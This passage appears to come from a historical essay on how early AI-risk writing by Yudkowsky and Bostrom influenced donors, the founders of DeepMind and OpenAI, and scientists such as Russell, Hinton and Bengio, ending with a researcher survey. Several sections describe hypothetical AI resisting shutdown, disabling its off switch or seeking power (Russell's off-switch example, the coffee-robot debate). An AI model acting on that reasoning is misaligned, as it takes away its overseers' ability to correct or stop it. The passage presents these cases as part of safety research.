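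Hagey, Mallaby and the *New York Times* team all describe the introduction, so it probably happened much as they say. Its importance is less certain. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, which suggests he would have looked for another way to reach Thiel. Thiel's motives also seem to have had little to do with safety. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. In a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Shortform (2026) gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, who argued for the deal when most people saw AI as a dead end. Still, few investors in 2010 would have listened to anyone proposing to build AGI,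 and Thiel had for years funded conferences on the subject run by Yudkowsky's institute.

Metz and colleagues write that all three DeepMind founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, but this is a loose description. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", and the Millicosm reviewer concludes that Suleyman never believed in such ideas.

The only documented help Yudkowsky gave DeepMind was a talk and an introduction, and nobody has identified an essay that played a part. His essays may explain why people in Silicon Valley listened to him, as the rationalist writer Zack Davis argued in an email to Metz in August 2025. Davis noted that Kurzweil was far better known but hadn't inspired a comparable movement. He thought that talk of immortality and superintelligence reminded people of religion, whereas Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning seemed credible to people used to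 the language of science and technology. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, suggested to Metz that warnings of doom pay better than correct predictions. Davis's explanation may be right about later readers, but it cannot apply to Legg, who heard the talk six years before Overcoming Bias began and credits Kurzweil's book with his forecast.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the clearest case of a donor persuaded by the essays themselves. He told Edge that he sold his shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005 and then gradually left. Around 2009 he came across Yudkowsky's writing. He said in later interviews that it had convinced him that advanced AI was a serious danger, and that he had arranged to meet Yudkowsky.

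Tallinn gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and then helped start new ones. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and told him he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price, who later described the ride in the *New York Times*, was struck that someone so practical could believe this. In 2012 they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe nine years earlier. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

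Tallinn helped to create a university research centre within about three years of reading Yudkowsky's essays. The centre also depended on a taxi ride, Price's position and Rees's reputation, but Tallinn says that the essays came first, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate their influence. He also invested in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round, so reading the essays led him to fund AI companies as well as the people who worry about them.

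### Elon Musk's ten million dollars

Elon Musk seems to have heard the warning in conversation. As Metz and colleagues tell it, he met Hassabis around 2012 at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund, and the two later had lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

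Yudkowsky may deserve a little credit for this lunch, because he had introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis met Musk through Thiel's fund. This is only an inference, and Hassabis, who was good at meeting people he wanted to meet, might have found Musk anyway.

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already known of the danger for about two years, but the book may have given him the detailed case for it. In January 2015, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial.

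That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Bostrom, and a MIRI project received $250,000. Most of the other recipients were university researchers. A computer scientist with no ties to the rationalists could now win a grant for AI safety work, which had hardly been possible a year before.

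### Why Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, recorded his doubts about AI risk in unusual detail. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that he knew of the issue only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar. The early writers and their friends had brought it to his attention, but he did not think it deserved donors' money.

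Karnofsky gave his reasons in a long post on LessWrong in May 2012. One was that the institute seemed to assume future AI systems would be agents, which act on the world to achieve a goal, when they might be tools, which only give information. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, but doesn't steer the car. He thought that if people could build very powerful AI in the same way, much of the danger the institute described would not arise. He also complained that the institute had few achievements and no impressive endorsements. He took the silence of computer scientists as a sign that they had good counterarguments and could not be bothered to state them.

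He was still sceptical the next year. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he asked Yudkowsky and his colleagues whether their mathematical work was likely to help directly, and whether they were trying to reach the right people.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and he explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the questions. He had also expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, because he had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. Instead the book won a good deal of praise,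 Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he saw used his own argument about tools.

Progress in AI also changed Karnofsky's mind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, so this method might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also been counting on people being able to see how a system reaches its answers, and deep learning made that harder. He had considered both possibilities before, but took them seriously only once he saw the excitement about the new methods.

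This is some of the best evidence on whether the early writing or the technology mattered more, because Karnofsky had known MIRI's arguments for years before either Bostrom's book or the rise of deep learning, and they had not persuaded him. He calls the reception of *Superintelligence* and the 2015 conference the most important factor in changing his mind, and lists what he learnt about machine learning as another. The early writers had made him aware of the problem, but he wanted confirmation from people with more standing. His friends in AI also told him that many points in Bostrom's book were new to their colleagues, so a decade of essays had barely reached the researchers whose opinion he was waiting for.

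Karnofsky nonetheless called the community's concern with AI a case of "genuine early insight and impact" and resolved to pay more attention to its ideas. His social life had also changed. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he judged this a real but minor influence. He may be right, though people are not good at judging how much their friends have influenced them.

The change of mind had large financial consequences. The table gives some of the early grants that Open Philanthropy announced.

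| Year | Recipient | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for its grants programme | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2018 | FHI, for work on several global risks | £13.4 million |

OpenAI received about seven times the combined total of the two grants in the table to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. When it made the first of those grants, Open Philanthropy said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It believed the early writers had found an important problem, but it mostly paid other people to work on it. By 2024 it had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its roughly $2.8 billion in total giving, according to a LessWrong analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

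The OpenAI grant also shows how closely funders and researchers were connected. Karnofsky joined the company's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Because of these ties, the funding can't be explained only by what people had read, though they don't prove that the grant was a mistake.

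### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have started worrying about AI between early 2014 and early 2015. In February 2014 he wrote on his blog that AI probably would not work, though people were too pessimistic about its chances. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Bostrom's book came out in between, and Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic.

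Altman's 2015 post also repeats the argument behind the paperclip example, that a machine could kill us without being evil. In the sequel, published a few weeks later, he thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts of both posts. Yudkowsky's ideas had therefore reached Altman by 2015, both through Bostrom's book and through people who knew Yudkowsky well. The evidence for this is Altman's own posts, which he wrote before he had a company to defend.

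Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at the payments company Stripe, where he worked before OpenAI. This does not show what he took from the site's essays, and Stripe's engineers may have enjoyed the essays on reasoning more than those on AI.

The immediate motives for starting OpenAI were more personal and more commercial. At his birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, Musk argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about whether machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital forms of life. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, report that the friendship ended soon afterwards. Musk was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind. The plan for OpenAI came out of a dinner he had with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party.

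Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI over its change from a charity to a business, and the case went to trial in 2026. The lawsuit made public an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, two months before the party. Altman wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

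Musk and Altman thought that whoever built AGI might decide the fate of humanity, which made Google's lead seem intolerable. They got this belief partly from Bostrom and, more distantly, from Yudkowsky. In May 2015 Altman used it as a reason to build AGI. They could also have feared Google without any theory of superintelligence, and Musk may have wanted his own laboratory after losing a bidding war.

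The table compares the main steps from the early writers to donors and founders.

| Who influenced whom | How | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Legg, 2000 | A talk | Legg's testimony, through a journalist |
| Yudkowsky and Thiel, on DeepMind's behalf, 2010 | An introduction | Several journalists' accounts |
| Yudkowsky and Tallinn, about 2009 | Essays, then a meeting | Tallinn's testimony |
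| Hassabis and Musk, about 2012 | A conversation | Journalists' account |
| Bostrom and Musk, 2014 | A book | Musk's public recommendation; its effect is an inference |
| Bostrom and Karnofsky, 2014 | A book and its reception | Karnofsky's testimony |
| Bostrom and Altman, 2014–15 | A book | Altman's blog; its effect is an inference |
| LessWrong and Brockman, before 2015 | A reading group | Reports; its effect is an inference |

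In the table, online essays come first only for Tallinn and perhaps Brockman. Bostrom's book appears three times and owed a good deal to Yudkowsky's earlier work, so the essays also had an indirect effect that the table doesn't show.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

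Altman knows first-hand how the decision to start OpenAI was made, and the journalists support his account of DeepMind. His judgement that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much less reliable. He leaves out Geoffrey Hinton, for example, whose work on neural networks made the present systems possible. Altman also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky by naming him as one of OpenAI's inspirations, because Yudkowsky was telling the public that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed.

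The warnings sped up AI only if DeepMind and OpenAI depended on them and AI moved faster because the two companies existed. Legg is unsure about the second condition. He told Patel that DeepMind had probably accelerated progress a little, but that many of the same advances would have come before long, because researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea.

The events of 2012 support him. That autumn Hinton and two students published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy, and then invited companies to bid for them. Metz and colleagues report that Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million. DeepMind dropped out early. Large companies were already competing for deep learning, for reasons that had nothing to do with LessWrong. DeepMind did more to change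 what people thought possible when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, which most researchers had expected to take another ten years. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT later pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot. It is reasonable to think that DeepMind and OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by some years, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had severely damaged humanity's chances of survival. He blamed Musk, who in his view had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among the people building AGI by turning the question into one of who would own the technology. Hassabis had similar regrets. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he had imagined a small group of elite scientists building safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. He was also angry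 that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had backed a rival after hearing DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board in August 2015.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers think he is too hard on himself. They argue that somebody was going to build AGI, and that without DeepMind and OpenAI it would have been a finance firm or a large technology company that had never considered the danger. They think it was better to have leaders who had at least read the arguments. In his 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing it results that would make its AI safe. This supports the readers' case, because if safety is hard to add late in a project, it helps to have founders who already care about it.

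DeepMind's record gives this argument some support. Legg said the company had always had a safety group, and he thought its papers had given the subject some credibility. But the company's first safety hire, around 2013, would only take the job part-time because he feared that giving up other research would hurt his career. The founders also turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their conditions for a sale. They wanted a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee AGI, and Google agreed to both.

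By 2026 DeepMind's oversight board no longer existed and the company was selling military technology to governments, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*. OpenAI began as a charity, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and lost a group of researchers who disliked its commercial direction. They founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls, and two years later accepted $6 billion in investment from Amazon and Google.

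The companies' concern for safety did not stop them from racing one another. In his 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg said that awareness of AI risk was too low, but he feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a smaller and more public version of this. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, AI companies had until then been fairly cautious about releasing new models. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

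## Why prominent AI scientists took up the concern

A few donors and founders could start institutes and companies, but most scientists took their view of AI risk from the leaders of their profession. In 2009 those leaders were sceptical. Their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had just looked into the question.

### The panel of 2008–09

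In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then the association's president, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its 25 members included Tom Mitchell, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known figures in deep learning. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not members.

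AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. In the panel's brief, AAAI traced the worry to Good, Vinge and popular films, and did not mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They named Kurzweil as the leading optimist and said that novels and films fuelled the fears. The panel seems to have been responding to Kurzweil and films rather than to Yudkowsky, although his institute was nine years old by then and his Oxford chapter had been out for a year.

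The panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The biologists had paused some of their research because it was moving so fast. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists, by contrast, openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing, which was one reason the panellists were calm. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the "radical outcomes" were.

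The panel also wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The chairs did not say who disagreed with whom, so there may have been a good deal of dissent despite the word "overall".

### Stuart Russell

Russell spoke out about a decade before Hinton and Bengio, and by then he had long been asking what happens if AI research succeeds. According to Chace, in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, the last chapter of the first edition of Russell's textbook, from the mid-1990s, was called "What if we succeed?" Slides that Russell used in 2015 include a passage about a character in a David Lodge novel who confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking, "What if you were right?" According to the passage, AI researchers can be just as confused when someone asks what happens if they succeed. It also names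 the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky's earliest writing dates from 1996, so Russell cannot have gotten the question from it.

In August 2013 Russell raised the concern with his colleagues at a big AI conference in Beijing, where he chaired a panel with the same title as the old chapter. One of the five speakers was Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalls that the speakers argued about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Russell wanted AI researchers to organize themselves as scientists had done over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had done. The hall was full, although the panel was on a Friday afternoon after the last research talks and the panellists had wondered whether anyone would turn up.

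Russell reached a much larger audience the next spring with help from Stephen Hawking, a more famous scientist. They wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought humanity's response was roughly to promise to leave the lights on. They complained that there was little serious research outside four non-profit institutes: the Cambridge centre, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

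The article came out a few months before *Superintelligence*, so Russell cannot have spoken up because of the published book. But he already knew people in Bostrom's circle. Bostrom thanked him in the book for discussions, and the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) listed Russell, Hawking and Tegmark as advisers to the centre Tallinn had helped found.

Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that nobody had come up with "even a plausible story" about how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines forever. He blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine achieves it. King Midas similarly got exactly what he asked the gods for, and starved because his food turned to gold. Russell added that the only reason chess programs don't bribe the referee or hypnotise their opponents is that they are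 too stupid to think of it.

New programs also impressed Stuart Russell. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he described one that had taught itself to play a video game without being told what an alien or a bullet was. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said.

Russell thought of his remedy on the Paris Metro, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI ought to improve human experience but does not know what makes an experience good. *AI and Uncertainty* dates this to a winter evening in 2014, while de Quetteville implies a date one or two years earlier in *Will AI rule the world?*. Russell concluded that a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are. His group at Berkeley later worked out why such a machine would let people switch it off.

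Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10.

- If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it lets her decide, and she knows which kind of plan it is, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. It can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

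The robot does best by letting the human control the off switch. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting for her, and if it also thought she might press the switch by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch. The argument depends on her judging the plan well, which is hard when the machine is much cleverer than she is.

Russell had been working on part of this since 1998, when he proposed that machines might infer what people want by watching what they do. He told de Quetteville that he was not greatly shocked to find that his field threatened humanity, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child. He did not credit Yudkowsky, LessWrong or Bostrom for his concern in any of these interviews, but the interviewers may not have asked, and a professor has little to gain by naming a blog.

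In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money. Its co-investigators, according to Surf Wiki, included Selman and Michael Wellman, who had both served on the sceptical panel. By then a graduate student could work on AI risk under some of the most respected people in the field.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

Tegmark thought the argument about AI had become "completely dysfunctional" by 2014. As he tells it in The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising the alarm, while AI researchers either ignored them or feared for their funding. The two groups hardly spoke, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Tegmark invited both to a hotel in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In the invitation, he put a picture of a man digging his car out of the snow beside one of the hotel's beach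 and asked where people would rather be.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the meeting's scientific committee, including Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Russell's co-author Peter Norvig, and all three founders of DeepMind. None of the eleven worked for MIRI or FHI. Tallinn funded the meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, both of which he had co-founded.

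The early writers and their colleagues attended the conference as guests. Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Katja Grace came from MIRI, and Bostrom brought several people from Oxford. The participants' biographies, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), list a MIRI researcher who did mathematics on "Friendly AI" on the same page as Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning and then president of AAAI. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", followed by a discussion with Yudkowsky, Vinge and Shane Legg. The programme included the question of whether "friendly AI" was possible. Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel, was now debating the idea with Yudkowsky, who had published his essay on the term fourteen years earlier.

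No journalists attended the conference, and nobody could quote a speaker without permission. Tegmark remembers people who had thought each other crazy finding each other quite reasonable over lunch and wine. He says that much of the taboo faded once researchers saw that safety could mean technical work instead of public calls to "stop". Tegmark organised the conference and had reason to remember it as a success, but Holden Karnofsky, who had no stake in it, also gave it as a main reason for changing his mind. *Activism by the AI Community* calls the conference "a landmark event".

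The open letter that followed was so mild that almost anyone could sign it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", but does not mention extinction or superintelligence. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three most prominent pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did Yudkowsky.

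Eight of the 25 members of the 2008–09 panel are on the letter's list of prominent signatories. They may not have changed their minds, since the panel had already asked for more research on controlling complex systems. The letter cites the panel as one of its forerunners. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and noted that many of the association's fellows had signed it.

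The longer document attached to the letter contains the early writers' ideas. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, one of its researchers, wrote the first draft. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins with jobs, self-driving cars and software bugs. One example, from Russell's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and collects the same dirt again.

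The part on long-term research is much closer to LessWrong's concerns. It covers machines that resist being switched off or try to acquire resources, and cites Bostrom, several MIRI reports and a paper Yudkowsky co-wrote. It also suggests that researchers might extend or criticise approaches MIRI had begun. Russell and colleagues quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism, but argued that the chance of someone building machines that surpass people at most mental tasks only had to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in this research, just as people insure their homes against a fire they don't expect. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

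The clearest path from the early essays to mainstream AI research began when Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn. Tallinn helped found and fund the institutes behind the conference, which produced a research agenda that cited Yudkowsky's colleagues and carried the names of leading scientists. Tegmark's tact and Russell's reputation mattered at least as much, because without them the same money could have paid for another meeting of people who already agreed.

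### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton signed the letter in 2015 but did not campaign for its cause. Later that year the *New Yorker* reported a conversation he had with Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore knew the argument, and had met its best-known advocate, eight years before he spoke out.

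Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. In May he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His two main reasons for changing his mind were both about the machines.

Hinton's first reason was what language models could do. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a trillion connections and a human brain has about a hundred trillion. He suspected that backpropagation, the training method he had helped make famous, might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

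Hinton's second reason was that digital machines can share what they learn. A person has to put knowledge into sentences to share it, and a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information. A thousand copies of a neural network can each read a different part of the internet and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns from what all of them read. Hinton had spent years trying to make computers work more like brains, and he now thought digital intelligence might be superior.

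Hinton's explanation of how things could go wrong was almost exactly Omohundro's. A machine that can set its own sub-goals, he told the BBC, might decide that it needs more power, because power helps with nearly anything else. He may have learnt this from Bostrom or from colleagues, or worked it out himself. His interviews that spring do not show which, and he does not seem to have traced his change of mind to any essay or book. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of his who took AI risk seriously, had been in Puerto Rico and later helped to found OpenAI. The two may well have discussed it, but nothing Hinton said that May shows that such talks changed his mind.

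### Yoshua Bengio and his students

Bengio had been hearing the argument for about as long, partly from people in his own laboratory. David Krueger, who studied there in the 2010s, has been arguing with other AI researchers about the end of humanity for more than 12 years. He remembers that most did not want to hear about it at first. They dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy and Russell as an old-school researcher who had missed the rise of machine learning.

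According to Krueger, Bengio moved fairly soon from thinking the worry was nonsense to thinking it valid but not urgent. By 2016 other researchers had also become polite. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult. He thinks the arrival of large language models finally made the field take notice.

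Krueger's account is more believable because he plays down what argument can achieve, even though he has spent his career on this cause. The change he saw before language models still mattered, because students who can mention a subject without ruining their prospects can also publish on it. But few of his colleagues became worried enough to change their own work.

Bengio heard from students and also read Russell. He wrote a cover recommendation for Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calling it essential reading for anyone who cares about our future, but he did not change his research. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. In March 2023 he signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than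 GPT-4 for six months. He has since said that he should have seen the danger sooner.

In May 2023 Bengio published an essay on how AI systems might go rogue. It has a section on instrumental goals and another on wireheading, both familiar subjects on LessWrong a decade earlier. When he started to worry, he could draw on existing analysis, much of which had reached him through Russell and younger researchers.

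| Scientist | Knew the argument by | Spoke out | Main reason given | Documented link to the early writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | The mid-1990s, in his own textbook | 2013–14 | Nobody knows how to control machines cleverer than people | Cited Bostrom and MIRI by 2015, but did not credit them with his worry |
| Hinton | 2015 | May 2023 | The abilities of language models, and how digital copies share knowledge | A conversation with Bostrom, with no stated effect |
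| Bengio | 2015 | Spring 2023 | ChatGPT and its successors | Indirect, through Russell's book and his own students |

Like Karnofsky, Hinton and Bengio had known the argument for years and acted on it only when something else made it seem urgent. For both scientists, that was the performance of new models. They would very likely have spoken out in 2023 even if LessWrong had never existed, though they might have had less to say about what could go wrong and fewer colleagues ready to join them.

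### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that was much blunter than the letter of 2015. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

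Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Russell also signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Horvitz, who had reported 14 years earlier that his profession was sceptical about losing control of machines, signed too.

The center credited Krueger with the idea of a one-sentence statement. Earlier letters had combined warnings about the risk with demands that many people rejected, such as a pause. Scientists could sign a short sentence if they agreed that the danger was real, even if they disagreed about what to do. The statement also gave no probability of extinction, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign.

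The statement depended on both possible causes. Language models had alarmed its most famous signatories, and an organisation from the AI safety community, with money from Open Philanthropy, collected their names. The statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war also resembles the list of dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter.

### The scientists who disagree

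LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign in 2023. Field cites his estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1%. Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the old panel, asked AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that a danger could be decades off and still deserve attention now.

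LeCun also debated the argument in detail with Russell, in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which would therefore stop anyone from switching it off before it had done so. LeCun identified this by name as the "instrumental convergence" argument. He answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell thought that nobody knew how to write such safeguards. LeCun understood Russell's argument, and their disagreement was about engineering.

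Many researchers have also doubted that present methods will lead to human-level AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cites a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They were judging only one route to it, and researchers who have seen the models of 2026 might answer differently.

### Concern without the vocabulary

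If the early writing had persuaded the profession directly, AI researchers ought to know its terms. Severin Field tested this with an online survey, mostly of people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that paid for the survey.

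| Term | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a standard idea in machine learning) | 43% |

The 63% includes both respondents who had never heard of instrumental convergence and those who had heard the term but knew nothing more, though people often report it as only the first group. Another 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well. The survey's abstract understates the share who had heard of it at all by giving it as this 21%.

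Concern about AI risk was more common among the respondents than familiarity with its terminology. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so at least one respondent in seven must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

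Researchers may know an idea without knowing its name. More than two-fifths of these respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on its training data, although most people who train neural networks do this every day. An idea can likewise lose its name as it passes from Omohundro to Bostrom, then to Russell and then to a newspaper. Researchers can also think of it themselves or get it from a film, and the survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

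About 43% of respondents thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Some must have believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the danger is exaggerated, which are compatible views. The response rate was 10%, so the survey probably attracted people who found the subject interesting.

Field suspects that scepticism comes partly from not knowing the safety literature. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so causation could run the other way. The link is also weak for instrumental convergence. Familiarity with that term had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which would account for only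 about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The survey included a small experiment on whether reading changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Readers liked Russell's excerpt best. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a poor substitute for reading Yudkowsky's essays for months, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

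## How the concern reached governments

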